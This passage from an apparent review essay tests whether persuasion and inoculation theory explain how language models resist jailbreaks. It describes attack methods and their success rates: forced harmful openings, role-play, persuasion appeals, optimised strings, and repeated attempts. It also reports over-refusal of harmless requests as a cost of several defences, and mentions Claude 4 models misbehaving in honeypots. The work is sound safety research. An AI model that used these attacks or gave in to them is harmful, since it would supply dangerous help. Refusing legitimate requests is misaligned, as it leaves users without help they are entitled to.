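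Nobody can search all possible text prompts, so developers approximate the maximum with human testers, an attacking model or a collection of known jailbreaks. The attacks used in training are usually weaker than those the model meets later, because the developer's search is limited and users can keep trying indefinitely. In this respect the training resembles a vaccine, which uses a weakened virus, although the formula specifies the strongest attack available. As in inoculation, the model also meets the attack early, paired with the right response, when giving in does no harm.

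The likeness is weaker for the two ingredients, threat and refutation. In McGuire's account, a person who feels threatened looks for reasons to support the belief, which may take days. A model doesn't do this between training steps. The nearest equivalent to threat is the loss, since a prompt that nearly succeeded usually produces a larger correction than one the model easily refused, but the correction only makes the intended response more probable. Refutation is often missing too, because the intended response may be the same short refusal whatever the attacker argued.

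### Exposure without refutation

Consistency training comes close to testing the effect of exposure alone. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that models often refuse a harmful request made directly but answer it inside a role-play or another hostile framing. If the framing shouldn't matter, the model's own answer to the direct request can serve as the training target for the framed version.

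The researchers gave each model plain harmful requests and recorded its refusals. They then wrapped the same requests in jailbreaks, for example by adding text around a request or hiding it in a long list of harmless ones. They kept only the cases in which the model had refused the plain request but answered the wrapped one, which left between 830 and 1,330 examples per model. They then trained the model to respond to each wrapped request with the refusal it had given to the plain version.

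The model writes each refusal before it sees the jailbreak, so the refusal may give reasons that support refusing, but it can't refute the jailbreak's arguments. On one set of harmful requests, this training reduced the attack success rate for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%. The test included some kinds of jailbreak that were used in training and some that weren't. The training also made the model noticeably less willing to answer harmless requests that look harmful.

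Another version of the method leaves out the response altogether. It trains the model so that its internal activations on the wrapped prompt match those it originally had on the plain one, by reducing

E_{t,l} ‖ h_θ(wrapped) − h₀(plain) ‖²

where h_θ is the activation in the model being trained, h₀ is the activation in the original model, and the average runs over every layer l and every position t in the closing stretch of text that the two prompts share. Training on activations lowered the attack success rate much less than training on responses. Gemini 2.5 Flash still gave in to 38.1% of attacks on average over two test sets, compared with 5.7% after training on responses. But it answered 88.3% of the harmless requests that look harmful, against 75.5%. Some protection is therefore possible without showing the model a single refusal, let alone a rebuttal.

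Irpan and colleagues also tried direct preference optimization, which makes the refusal more likely and the model's own harmful answer less likely. This often reduced jailbreaks at least as much as training on recorded refusals, but it made the model refuse more harmless requests. It comes closer than their other methods to telling the model that a particular answer was wrong, though the training includes no reason why.

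### Practising under attack

In the original form of consistency training, the model imitates refusals recorded in advance. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, suspected that models trained this way memorise the surface of the examples. In their version, the model writes its own response to the hostile prompt at every step of training. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the plain request, then scores that response token by token:

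δₜ = log π_θ(yₜ | hostile prompt, y₍<t₎) − log π_T(yₜ | plain prompt, y₍<t₎)

The first term is the log probability that the model in training assigns to the token yₜ, and the second is the log probability that the frozen copy assigns to it. If the model begins a compliant answer with a word to which it assigns a probability of 0.5 and the frozen copy assigns 0.01, then δₜ is ln(0.5/0.01), or about 3.9. Training lowers such values, which makes the model less likely to choose words that lead into compliance.

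Han and colleagues trained three small open models on 100 harmful requests and tested them on 100 others. On a fixed set of jailbreaks, the untrained models gave in 32% to 38% of the time, and both forms of consistency training reduced this to between 0% and 4%. The researchers then trained a separate attacking model against each defended model, rewarding it for successful jailbreaks. This attacker broke the untrained models on 97% of requests on average. Against the recorded-refusal method it succeeded on about 12% of requests for one Qwen model and 4% for the other, and against the new method on 0% and 1%. (Their summary gives an average defence rate of 87% for the recorded-refusal method, but the detailed results imply about 95%.)

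Practice had an advantage here, whereas McGuire and Papageorgis found little difference between writing a defence and reading one. Practice differs from writing a defence because the model writes whatever the attack gets out of it, including the beginnings of harmful answers, and learns from the correction. The recorded-refusal method also seriously damaged the third model, gpt-oss-20b, whose accuracy on tests of science, mathematics and following instructions fell to single digits. It resisted attacks about as well as the model that had practised, but this is weak evidence for the method because the model could barely do anything else.

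Both studies support the view that refusals hold up better after exposure to attacks. They give much less support to the view that rebuttals matter, since training without them stopped nearly all the attacks in these tests. But neither study included models trained on rebuttals, and with attack success rates already close to zero, rebuttals could have lowered them only slightly. Harder attacks might show a difference.

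Inoculation prompting has a similar name, but its purpose is to limit what a model picks up from its training data, not to help it withstand hostile users. When the data contains a bad habit, such as cheating on programming tests, developers add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for that habit, so that the model learns to cheat when told to and not in general. They leave out the instruction when the model is in use. In a related method, recontextualization, developers generate a response under a prompt that encourages good behaviour, then train the model as if a prompt asking for bad behaviour had produced it. Irpan and colleagues note that training on recorded refusals can be seen as a form of recontextualization.

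### Training on lost arguments

Huang and colleagues, whose experiments on persuading models out of correct answers appear in the discussion of certainty, also tried training the models to resist. They collected 9,497 cases in which a model had given up a correct answer. For each of the six models, they drew 500 of these cases, 400 for training and 100 for testing. They trained each model to keep its answer and identify the other side's rhetorical tactic.

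They compared this with a simple instruction, placed before the conversation, to maintain correct answers despite persuasive arguments. The scores below are the percentage of questions on which the model was not talked out of a right answer.

| Model | No defence | Instruction only | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.1 | 95.0 | 98.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7 | 72.1 | 79.3 |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 33.1 | 59.5 | 63.1 |
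| Qwen 2.5-7B | 39.2 | 41.8 | 41.4 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 13.1 | 39.2 | 13.7 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 9.1 | 24.5 | 11.5 |

Training made GPT-4o-mini almost impossible to persuade and more than doubled Mistral's resistance, but it barely helped either Llama model, even though both had trained on their own failures. When Huang and colleagues also asked for a confidence score with each answer, the trained Llama models still reached only 17.3% and 30.5%. Inoculation theory doesn't explain why the same treatment would work on some models and not others. The training method may be part of the reason. GPT-4o-mini was trained through OpenAI's own service and the others with QLoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. But Mistral and the Llama models were all trained with QLoRA and had very different results, so the method can't be the whole explanation.

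The instruction to hold firm is close to a bare warning. It accounts for 35 of the 38 points that GPT-4o-mini gained with training, and it worked better than training on both Llama models. This fits Benoit's finding that warnings help by themselves, although the instruction also tells the model what to do, which a warning doesn't.

Identifying a tactic is also not quite what McGuire meant by refutation. Fransen and colleagues distinguish inoculation, which addresses arguments about a particular belief, from teaching people to recognise manipulation in general. They doubt that recognising a manipulative message is enough to resist it. Huang and colleagues' training is mostly of the second kind. They had no comparison group that trained on the same conversations without naming the tactics, so the gains could have come from exposure alone.

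### Warning a model about false notices

In *Beyond Belief*, the most direct test of the theory on models, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied whether models that can use tools would act on misinformation. They wrote 196 false notices, such as fake payment demands and bogus schedule changes, and paired each with a legitimate notice from the same fictional organisation. Five models first rated a notice's credibility on a seven-point scale. A simulated user then asked them to do what the notice said, using simulated tools for tasks such as payments and calendar changes.

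Kanaan and colleagues added one of several messages beforehand. One was only a warning about misleading information. Two others were prebunks, which combined the warning with a misleading example and its refutation, much like McGuire's refutational defence. The examples were written as either news reports or instructions to the reader. The control was an unrelated text of similar length. The table gives the percentage of false notices on which each model took the harmful action.

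| Model | Unrelated text | Warning | Prebunk (reports) | Prebunk (instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74 | 53 | 62 | 63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87 | 79 | 81 | 82 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 73 | 52 | 56 | 57 |
| Qwen3 14B | 99 | 97 | 99 | 99 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 29 | 7 | 16 | 11 |

The warning clearly reduced harmful actions in every model except Qwen. Neither prebunk did better than the warning in any model, and on Llama both did significantly worse. This contradicts the prediction that threat with refutation would work better than threat alone.

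A defender of inoculation could reasonably point out that the examples in the prebunks were different from the notices in the test, and that McGuire's refutations worked best against the objections they had answered. Many false notices also contain no argument to refute. A message saying that a meeting has moved to another building, for example, just makes a false claim that the model had no way to check. The prebunks may therefore have lacked what made refutation useful to McGuire's students. They were also part of the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show what training on refutations would do.

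The warning also made models more cautious about genuine notices. Gemini carried out 48% of legitimate requests, down from 89%, so some of its apparent resistance was a general reluctance to act.

Asking for a credibility rating was itself a defence. Without that question, harmful actions rose by 15 percentage points on average. This seems to conflict with Huang and colleagues' finding that asking models for a confidence score usually made them easier to persuade, but a confidence score invites the model to doubt its own answer rather than the message. The credibility question invites doubt about the message, which is closer to inoculation theory, where threat should make people examine the attack more closely.

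Even after rating a notice as untrustworthy, models took the harmful action in 27% to 99% of cases, depending on the model.

Kanaan and colleagues therefore also trained two of the models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on 249 false notices paired with refusals and 249 genuine ones paired with the correct action. They trained a control version of each model only on genuine notices. They then tested all versions on 204 attacks adapted from real scam texts and fact-checked false claims. When the models rated credibility first, the original Llama took the harmful action 77.5% of the time, the control version 97.2% and the version trained on false notices 27.3%. For Gemma, the figures were 86.8%, 98.7% and 15.5%.

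In the control condition, training only on genuine requests made both models more likely to carry out fraudulent ones. Exposure to attacks had a large benefit, although the Gemma model trained this way correctly handled only 83.9% of genuine requests, compared with 99.3% for its control.

Much of the protection disappeared when the researchers left out the credibility question. The trained Llama then took the harmful action 70.9% of the time, with large differences between training runs, and Gemma did so 43.8% of the time. Exposure to false notices seems to have taught the models to act on a doubt they had just expressed, more than to raise the doubt without being asked.

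## The view that resistance depends on training mechanics

Training on reasons, on a character or on attacks always works by changing the probabilities of a model's next token. It may therefore be possible to explain resistance without mentioning attitudes. On this view, a refusal holds if training changed those probabilities enough, at enough positions in the response and for enough kinds of input. An attack succeeds by reaching a position or a kind of input where training barely changed the probabilities.

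The view that resistance depends on training mechanics must be true in a weak sense, because a model's probabilities determine what it is likely to write. The view is testable only if measurements taken before any attack predict which attacks succeed, whatever the training data was about.

According to *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026), safety training makes a model more likely to use refusals it could already produce but does not remove its ability to write harmful material. If so, how well a refusal holds up under adversarial pressure depends on where training changed the probabilities.

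### A few tokens deep

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The researchers also tested the pretrained base version of the model, which gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When they made its answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. The base model had already learned that in ordinary text, an apology of this kind usually leads to more refusal. Safety training could therefore make a model look safe just by changing the first few words of its answers.

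To find out whether training had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared the safety-trained ("aligned") model with the base model at each position k of a harmful answer, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

Dₖ = Σᵥ π_aligned(v | x, y₍<ₖ₎) · ln [ π_aligned(v | x, y₍<ₖ₎) / π_base(v | x, y₍<ₖ₎) ]

In this formula, x is the request, y₍<ₖ₎ is the answer so far, and v runs over every possible next token. The divergence is zero where the two models agree. Suppose the aligned model gives a refusing word a probability of 0.98 and a compliant word 0.02 at the first position, while the base model gives them 0.20 and 0.80. The divergence is then about 1.48. Thirty tokens into a harmful answer, the aligned model might give the next harmful word a probability of 0.85 and the base model 0.90, with the rest on one other word. The divergence there is about 0.01.

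In both the Llama and the Gemma models that Qi and colleagues examined, the divergence was high over the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. The early difference is enough to stop a harmful answer in normal use, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the first token has a probability of 0.001, the answer is very unlikely however probable the rest is. But the training does little to prevent a harmful answer once its opening is in place, and some systems let users write the opening themselves. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the aligned Llama model continued harmfully 42.1% of the time.

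They suggest that ordinary training data produces this pattern. People who write example answers don't start with harmful instructions and then refuse partway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal hardly ever produces the middle of a harmful answer, so the grader rarely has a chance to penalize one.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai et al., 2026) adds a mathematical reason why early tokens receive more of the training than later ones. Training usually minimises −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct next token, and the derivative of this loss with respect to that token's logit is p − 1. The correction is therefore 0.95 in size if the model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.05, but only 0.01 if it gives a later word 0.99 because the refusal is already under way. Lyu and colleagues prove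 that when the base model is nearly certain of the later tokens, training leaves its behaviour at those positions close to what it was. In the two Llama models they measured, however, the average probability levelled off at around 0.5, which still leaves a sizeable correction. The proof therefore helps explain why early tokens receive more of the training, but it is a weaker explanation of why later ones would receive almost none.

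### Training a model to recover

If refusals are fragile because training is shallow, deeper training should make them harder to break. Qi and colleagues tested this by further training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests. In half of these examples, the answer began with up to 100 tokens of harmful text and then switched to a refusal. The rest were ordinary refusals. They also mixed in harmless instructions to preserve the model's other abilities. After this training, the model's divergence from the base model increased at later token positions, and attack success rates fell.

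| Attack | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Forced harmful start, 5 tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Forced harmful start, 40 tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Computer-optimised text added to the request | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Unusual sampling settings | 54.9 | 11.3 |

The forced starts closely resemble the training examples, so inoculation theory would also predict those gains. The other two results are better evidence for depth, because the recovery examples included neither kind of attack.

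Later work found limits to this remedy. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) began the replies of a range of models with much longer harmful text. After 500 tokens of it, Gemma 2 9B almost never refused. A version with recovery training refused between 47% and 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests, so the training had delayed the failure but did not eliminate it. Recovery training did not help against one attack that rewrites the request, which succeeded 94% of the time with the training and 92% without it.

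Lyu and colleagues found another gap by forcing a 50-token harmful passage into the middle of a refusal. They compared three further-trained versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat.

| Further training | Success of forced starts (%) | Success of passages within a refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 80.4 | 80.4 |
| Recovery from a harmful start | 9.0 | 22.3 |
| Recovery from a harmful passage within a refusal | 11.0 | 3.4 |

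They conclude that depth is an incomplete goal, and that a model should learn to leave a harmful course wherever it begins. A defender of the mechanical view can easily accept this. It means researchers should measure probabilities after many different partial answers, including ones the model would rarely write unprompted, not just along a single harmful answer.

Zhang and colleagues also found a way to bring refusals back without retraining. A chat model's input has a marker at the start of each assistant turn. When they inserted this marker again in the middle of a harmful answer, the model often began to refuse. Gemma 2 9B did so between 79% and 94% of the time after a 500-token harmful start. This is probably because refusals in training always came straight after the marker. The result fits the mechanical view very well, since an attitude would not normally depend on a formatting mark.

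In the same experiments, a simple classifier that read the activations at the reinserted marker flagged nearly all the harmful answers, even 2,500 tokens in. Information about the harm was therefore present in the network, but it did not affect the next word. The reasoning models Yong and Bach studied showed a similar gap between recognising harm and refusing.

### The same data in a different order

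In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) made refusals deeper without any recovery examples. They took three open models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, whose built-in safeguards had already been removed, and trained them by direct preference optimization on pairs of safe and unsafe responses. The standard method presents the pairs in random order and penalises the model for moving far from its starting point.

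Their method sorts the pairs by difficulty. A pair is easy if the untrained model's own answer is already closer in meaning to the safe response than to the unsafe one. Training runs in three stages of increasing difficulty, and each stage introduces harder pairs gradually. After each stage, the method resets the penalty to measure movement from the newly trained model, which lets the model move further overall from where it started.

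To measure depth, Kumar and colleagues calculated how much training had suppressed each token of 200 unsafe responses:

δ(t) = ln π_before(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎) − ln π_after(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎)

Over positions 20 to 100, average suppression was 3.3 with the standard method and 9.0 with the curriculum. At these positions, standard training therefore made a typical unsafe token about 27 times less likely (e³·³), and the curriculum made it about 8,100 times less likely (e⁹). The average success rate of five kinds of jailbreak fell from 37.4% to 20.9%.

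The best evidence so far for the mechanical view comes from comparing two versions of each model trained on the same pairs. Both saw the same reasons, character and attacks, but one resisted much better. On Qwen3-8B, attacks that forced the model to start its response harmfully succeeded 60.0% of the time after standard training. Gradually introducing harder pairs reduced this to 44.6%, a version of the staged method without gradual introduction reduced it to 43.0%, and the full curriculum reduced it to 23.5%.

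Depth may not explain the improvement, however. Total suppression was about three times as large in all three models, but the success rate of forced starts fell by 61% in Qwen and only 30% in Llama. The curriculum also cut the rate of harmful answers on ordinary safety tests from 23.5% to 9.9%, so some of the improvement under attack may come from a stronger tendency to refuse at the first token.

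### Small changes inside the model

Refusals can also weaken without any attempt to persuade the model. Companies often quantize a model, storing its weights at lower precision, to make it cheaper to run. *Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu et al., 2026) found that storing the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct in 4 bits raised the attack success rate on a standard set of harmful requests from 10.7% to 21.0%. Average accuracy on tests of general ability fell only from 67.8% to 65.3%.

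Adding random noise to the activations appeared to do more damage. At the highest noise level, one automated judge counted 62.7% of attacks as successful, while another counted 23.3%. General ability had also dropped to 51.8%, so the model may have been producing a lot of confused text. The quantization result is more convincing because the quantized model otherwise worked almost normally.

A rounding error contains no argument, so theories of persuasion have nothing to say about why it would weaken a refusal. On the mechanical view, safety training may have moved the weights only just far enough, leaving the model close to the boundary between refusing and complying. Liu and colleagues tried to move it further from the boundary by adding a short stage of training with the estimate

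g = [ f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv) ] / 2β · v

where f is the safety loss, θ the weights, v a random direction and β a small step. Because this estimate depends on the loss at shifted weights, it favours weights whose neighbours also refuse. With both weights and activations in 4 bits, ordinary further safety training lowered one judge's attack success rate from 37.0% to 25.0%, and the extra stage lowered it to 17.7%. In most other conditions the extra stage gained less than four points.

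Harmless further training can have a similar effect. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise dialogues, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. When they repeated the training with a strong penalty on changes to the first five tokens, the rate was only 3.2%, and the model learned to summarise almost as well. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reviews research that traces safety behaviour to very few neurons, layers and directions, which would help explain why unrelated training can disrupt it so quickly.

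Every prompt changes a chatbot's activations but not its weights. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that refusal often depends on a single direction in the activations, and that jailbreaks can often succeed just by suppressing it. The paper proposes training models to refuse through several independent pathways, so that an attack on one leaves the others working.

Another approach is latent adversarial training, in which developers disturb the model's activations during training instead of its input text. In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026), a model trained without disturbances fitted its refusal examples best but was the most vulnerable. The variety of disturbances mattered more than their number, since a small but varied set protected a model about as well as the complete set.

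### Kinds of input that safety training misses

Variety in the prompts matters for a similar reason. Safety training covers a much narrower range of text than pretraining, so a model may understand a harmful request in a rare language or an unusual format without having learned to refuse it. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, called this mismatched generalization and used it to design attacks that worked on the leading models of the time. They warned that larger models, which understand more kinds of input, could become more vulnerable unless developers broadened safety training to match.

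The use of software tools is a more recent example. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five open models 384 harmful requests in an ordinary chat and again with tools available, such as one for making wire transfers. Among the requests a model had refused in chat, between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) led to an unsafe tool call. *Mind the GAP* (2026), an earlier study, found the same kind of gap between chat and tool use.

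Anthropic used the coverage argument to explain its Claude 4 models' misbehaviour in honeypots. It said the models reverted to tendencies from pretraining where safety training had left a gap.

Gupta and colleagues' results also suggest that coverage can extend beyond the formats a model has trained on. Adding safety reminders to the system prompt cut Gemma 3 27B's rate of unsafe tool calls after a chat refusal from 25% to 3%. The reminders didn't train the model, so Gemma must already have learned something that could apply to tools. With the same reminders, Qwen's rate only fell from 63% to 39%.

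The curriculum study provides similar evidence. After standard training, the models gave harmful answers 29.7% of the time for types of harm that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts, compared with 16.5% for more common types. The curriculum reduced these rates to 7.5% and 4.4%. The models did worse on the less common types under both methods, but the curriculum removed about three quarters of the harmful answers in each group without adding any examples.

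### Whether mechanics can replace attitudes

A complete account of the brain cells behind a voter's opinion would show how certainty and importance affected that opinion, not that they had no effect. Similarly, depth and coverage may describe how a model implements resistance, while properties such as elaboration or embeddedness predict which training will produce it. Lu and colleagues' Assistant Axis can already be described both as a direction in the activations and as a measure of character.

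Some evidence suggests that what a model learns to do affects where in its output safety training has the most effect. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that learns to assess a conversation before deciding whether to help. The effect of safety training was spread over the assessment and peaked near the decision, not at the first few tokens. It then faded, and overwriting the decision changed whether the reply was safe, so the model still relied heavily on one point in its output. Assessing a request before answering is also not quite elaboration, since it happens after the disposition has formed.

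*Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) provides evidence for both sides. Its models learn to draft an answer and check it for safety before replying. This helped even when the training data came from only one collection of jailbreaks, which suggests that the checking itself was useful. Adding more varied jailbreaks improved resistance to unfamiliar ones, as the coverage argument predicts. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) reward models separately for assessing a request and for giving an answer consistent with that assessment, and report better safety than earlier methods. But they also changed how they selected the data and combined the updates, so the result can't be credited to the reasoning alone.

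In Li and colleagues' cheese experiment, different explanations led two models to generalise differently. This result is harder to explain on the mechanical view. A defender can correctly reply that the explanations were also training data, and changed the probabilities for different sets of inputs. But the easiest way to predict which inputs would be affected was to read the explanations.

Researchers could settle the matter by training models on plain refusals, on refusals with reasons and on a whole character, then measuring depth and coverage before attacking them. If models with the same depth and coverage resisted equally well regardless of how they were trained, that would favour the mechanical view. The attitude view would gain support if models trained on reasons gave in less often than others with the same depth and coverage, especially to attackers who argued against the rule.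 Li and colleagues' specs, which state the same rules with and without explanations, would be a good place to start.

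## Whether pressure on a model works as persuasion does

Elaboration, certainty, embeddedness and inoculation explain how people resist persuasion. They apply to jailbreaks only if a hostile prompt affects a model roughly the way an argument affects a person.

### Three kinds of attack

Some attackers use arguments or appeals, such as claiming a good purpose, citing an expert, flattering the model or saying that time is short. Anyone reading the conversation would recognise this as persuasion and could offer a counterargument. The word fits the messages, whether or not it also describes what happens inside the model.

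Other attackers set the request in a story, give the model another character to play, or disguise the request as an ordinary task. These methods are mostly not persuasion, because the attacker gives the model no reason to think that helping would be right. Disguising a request is closer to deception, while giving the model a role is more like casting an actor.

Attackers can also use numerical search, in which a program alters a string of characters step by step and keeps the changes that make a compliant answer more probable. The final string may mean nothing to a reader. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) reports that searches that can use the model's internals usually succeed more often than humanlike attacks, and that human testers often miss the strings that work. The mechanical view explains these attacks best. "Persuasion"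 doesn't describe them, because a meaningless string makes no claim that anyone could accept or reject.

Real attacks often combine appeals with role-play and rewording. Panfilov and colleagues studied such attacks in more than 600 pairings of an attacking model with a target model. They found that success correlated more strongly with the attacker's social-science scores than with its technical knowledge.

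### Seven principles of influence

The psychologist Robert Cialdini describes seven principles that make people more likely to agree to a request. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), which Cialdini co-wrote, tested them on GPT-4o mini. The researchers asked the model either to insult the user or to explain how to make a regulated drug. For each principle, they wrote one prompt that used it and a control prompt of similar length and tone that did not. Across 28,000 conversations, the model complied with 33.3% of the control prompts and 72.0% of the persuasive ones.

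In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter version of their experiment on three newer models that reason before answering: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. They asked for help making six regulated substances in 126,000 conversations. Compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3% with persuasion. These figures seem to include partial answers, since *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026) describes them as compliance "in some capacity".

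The table gives compliance without and with each principle.

| Principle | What the prompt adds | Insult, GPT-4o mini (%) | Regulated substances, three newer models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | An expert's backing | 31.9 → 72.4 | 25 → 35 |
| Commitment | An earlier, milder request that the model fulfilled | 18.8 → 100.0 | 47 → 83 |
| Liking | Praise | 28.3 → 49.6 | 19 → 26 |
| Reciprocity | A favour from the user | 12.2 → 22.5 | 24 → 31 |
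| Scarcity | Lack of time | 13.2 → 85.1 | 54 → 63 |
| Social proof | Other people or models doing the same | 90.4 → 95.8 | 57 → 76 |
| Unity | A shared identity | 2.1 → 46.5 | 23 → 45 |

In the newer study, compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and the rise was statistically significant in 19. Some rises were much larger than the averages. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance with one request went from 6% to 66% when the prompt implied a family tie.

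The average effect shrank from 39 percentage points to 16. Meincke and colleagues attribute this partly to the earlier study's older, non-reasoning model and partly to the insult being an easier request. The second reason is doubtful, because GPT-4o mini's compliance with the drug request had risen by 38 points, almost as much as with the insult. The prompts also changed between the studies, so the difference doesn't measure how much harder newer models are to persuade. The researchers chose substances for which models sometimes refused and sometimes complied, so the 16-point effect is weak evidence about requests that a model always refuses.

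A more serious problem is how much the control prompts differed. In the first study, Meincke and colleagues got compliance rates from 0.7% to 99.9% for the same drug request, depending on the neutral wording of the control prompt. In the second, the control rates ran from 19% to 57%. Neutral wording can evidently change a model's answer as much as persuasion does. Since each principle had only one pair of prompts, the 126,000 conversations amount to something closer to seven tests, repeated across models and substances. The persuasive prompt raised compliance in all seven, which would happen only once in 128 times if each persuasive prompt were equally likely to raise or lower it. So the general effect is probably real, but the size of any one principle's effect could easily be an accident of phrasing. The researchers warn against ranking the principles.

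In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), simulated emergency patients pressed 19 models for care such as antibiotics for sinusitis. The models gave in at similar rates whichever tactic the patient used. Differences between models accounted for about 64% of the variation left after allowing for tactic and medical scenario. A model one standard deviation more compliant than average had about 11.5 times the average odds of giving in (e²·⁴⁴). This suggests that a model's training matters more than the attacker's choice of appeal. It doesn't contradict Meincke and colleagues, who compared using a tactic with not using it.

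Meincke and colleagues suggest that models learned these responses from text in which people defer to experts and return favours, and that human graders then rewarded polite, cooperative answers. Meincke and Shapiro shared an observation with Dolan that fits this explanation. Telling a model that a survey of people favoured complying made it more likely to comply, but citing a survey of AIs had no effect. If models responded to social proof because they wanted to fit in with their peers, one might expect the survey of AIs to work at least as well.

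### Asking for less after a refusal

The door-in-the-face technique, which is less familiar, is a harder test of the comparison. Someone makes a large request, is turned down, and then asks for something smaller. In the original experiment (Cialdini et al., 1975), 50.0% of people agreed to the smaller request, compared with 16.7% of those who heard only that one. Later reviews found a reliable but much smaller effect.

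*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested whether nine commercial models would comply more with a small request after refusing a large one. In the tests, run in August 2026, the small request asked for one critical opinion about a type of institution, and the large one demanded a full ranking presented as objective fact. Claude Opus 5 answered the small request 29.3% of the time when asked directly and 65.8% of the time after refusing the large one. Three other Claude models also became more compliant. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 24.7% to 1.7%, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 also became less compliant. The remaining two models showed no clear change.

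People may resist a tactic when they notice it, but noticing probably doesn't explain the reversals, since none of the 5,400 replies that followed a large request mentioned a persuasion tactic. Jordan suggests that a model tends to continue the policy it stated in its previous reply. A model that has refused to rank institutions as a matter of fact can still offer an opinion without contradicting itself. If it has refused to write something usable, such as instructions or code, the refusal still covers a smaller piece of it. This fits the results from public benchmarks, where most of the refused requests were for usable content and the technique did not clearly help with any model.

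These opinions are very different from dangerous requests, and all 60 items came from one template. But the study includes larger and newer models than Meincke and colleagues tested, and it shows that even an effect well replicated in humans can have opposite directions in two models that respond almost identically when asked directly.

### No memory of having resisted

People carry their experience of resisting one attack into the next, and success can leave them more certain. But a model's weights stay the same after a conversation, so the next one starts from the same point unless the product saves notes and adds them to later prompts. Refusing many attacks does not make a model harder to break unless its developer trains it on those attempts.

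This weakens the certainty view, because it removes one way certainty grows. It also narrows the inoculation view, because a model gains lasting protection only from its developer's training.

An earlier refusal can still affect the model within the same conversation, where its text remains. Jordan cites an observational study of long attack conversations in which attacks succeeded 54.7% of the time overall, but 6.6% of the time when the model's first reply was a refusal. Some of that gap must reflect differences in how hard the requests were. In Jordan's own experiment, having just refused something unrelated made Claude Haiku 4.5 less likely to answer the small request, by 30.5 points, but made Opus 5 more likely to answer it, by 16.8 points. An attacker can remove an unwanted effect of a refusal by opening a new conversation.

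### A thousand fresh attempts

A model starts each new conversation with no memory of earlier ones, so repeating a request that rarely works raises the chance that it will work at least once. A friend asked for the same favour a thousand times would remember the earlier requests, lose patience and probably stop replying, so the answers would not be independent.

Suppose that a model refuses an attack 99.9% of the time and that attempts are independent. An attacker who tries 1,000 times then has a chance of 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, of succeeding at least once. This weakens the certainty view most, at least if certainty means the probability of refusing, because a model that is almost certain by that measure will probably still fail over that many attempts.

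Real attempts are not independent, for two reasons that have opposite effects on the overall success rate. First, some requests are much more likely to succeed than others. If half of all requests never succeed and the other half succeed 0.2% of the time, the average is still 0.1%. But after 1,000 attempts at each request, about 86% of the second half would have succeeded at least once and none of the first, or 43% overall. If every request had the same 0.1% chance on each attempt, the figure would be 63%. Second, attackers learn. They drop what fails, vary what nearly worked and reuse it on other requests, so later attempts can be more likely to succeed.

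*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of training open reasoning models to refuse. In the first, a model trains on a fixed set of answers it wrote earlier, including refusals written when instructed to refuse. In the second, self-distillation, the model writes new answers during training, and a frozen copy of the original model, given an added instruction, corrects them token by token. The researchers then tried 113 human-written jailbreaks three times each on 159 harmful requests, making 339 attempts per request. They report both the average success rate and the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeded. The last column shows what 339 independent attempts would give at the same average rate.

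| Model and training | Average success (%) | At least one success (%) | At least one, if independent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, recorded answers | 1.4 | 90.6 | 99 |
| Qwen3-8B, self-distillation | 0.7 | 61.6 | 91 |
| R1-Distill-8B, recorded answers | 10.8 | 98.1 | over 99.9 |
| R1-Distill-8B, self-distillation | 20.9 | 98.7 | over 99.9 |

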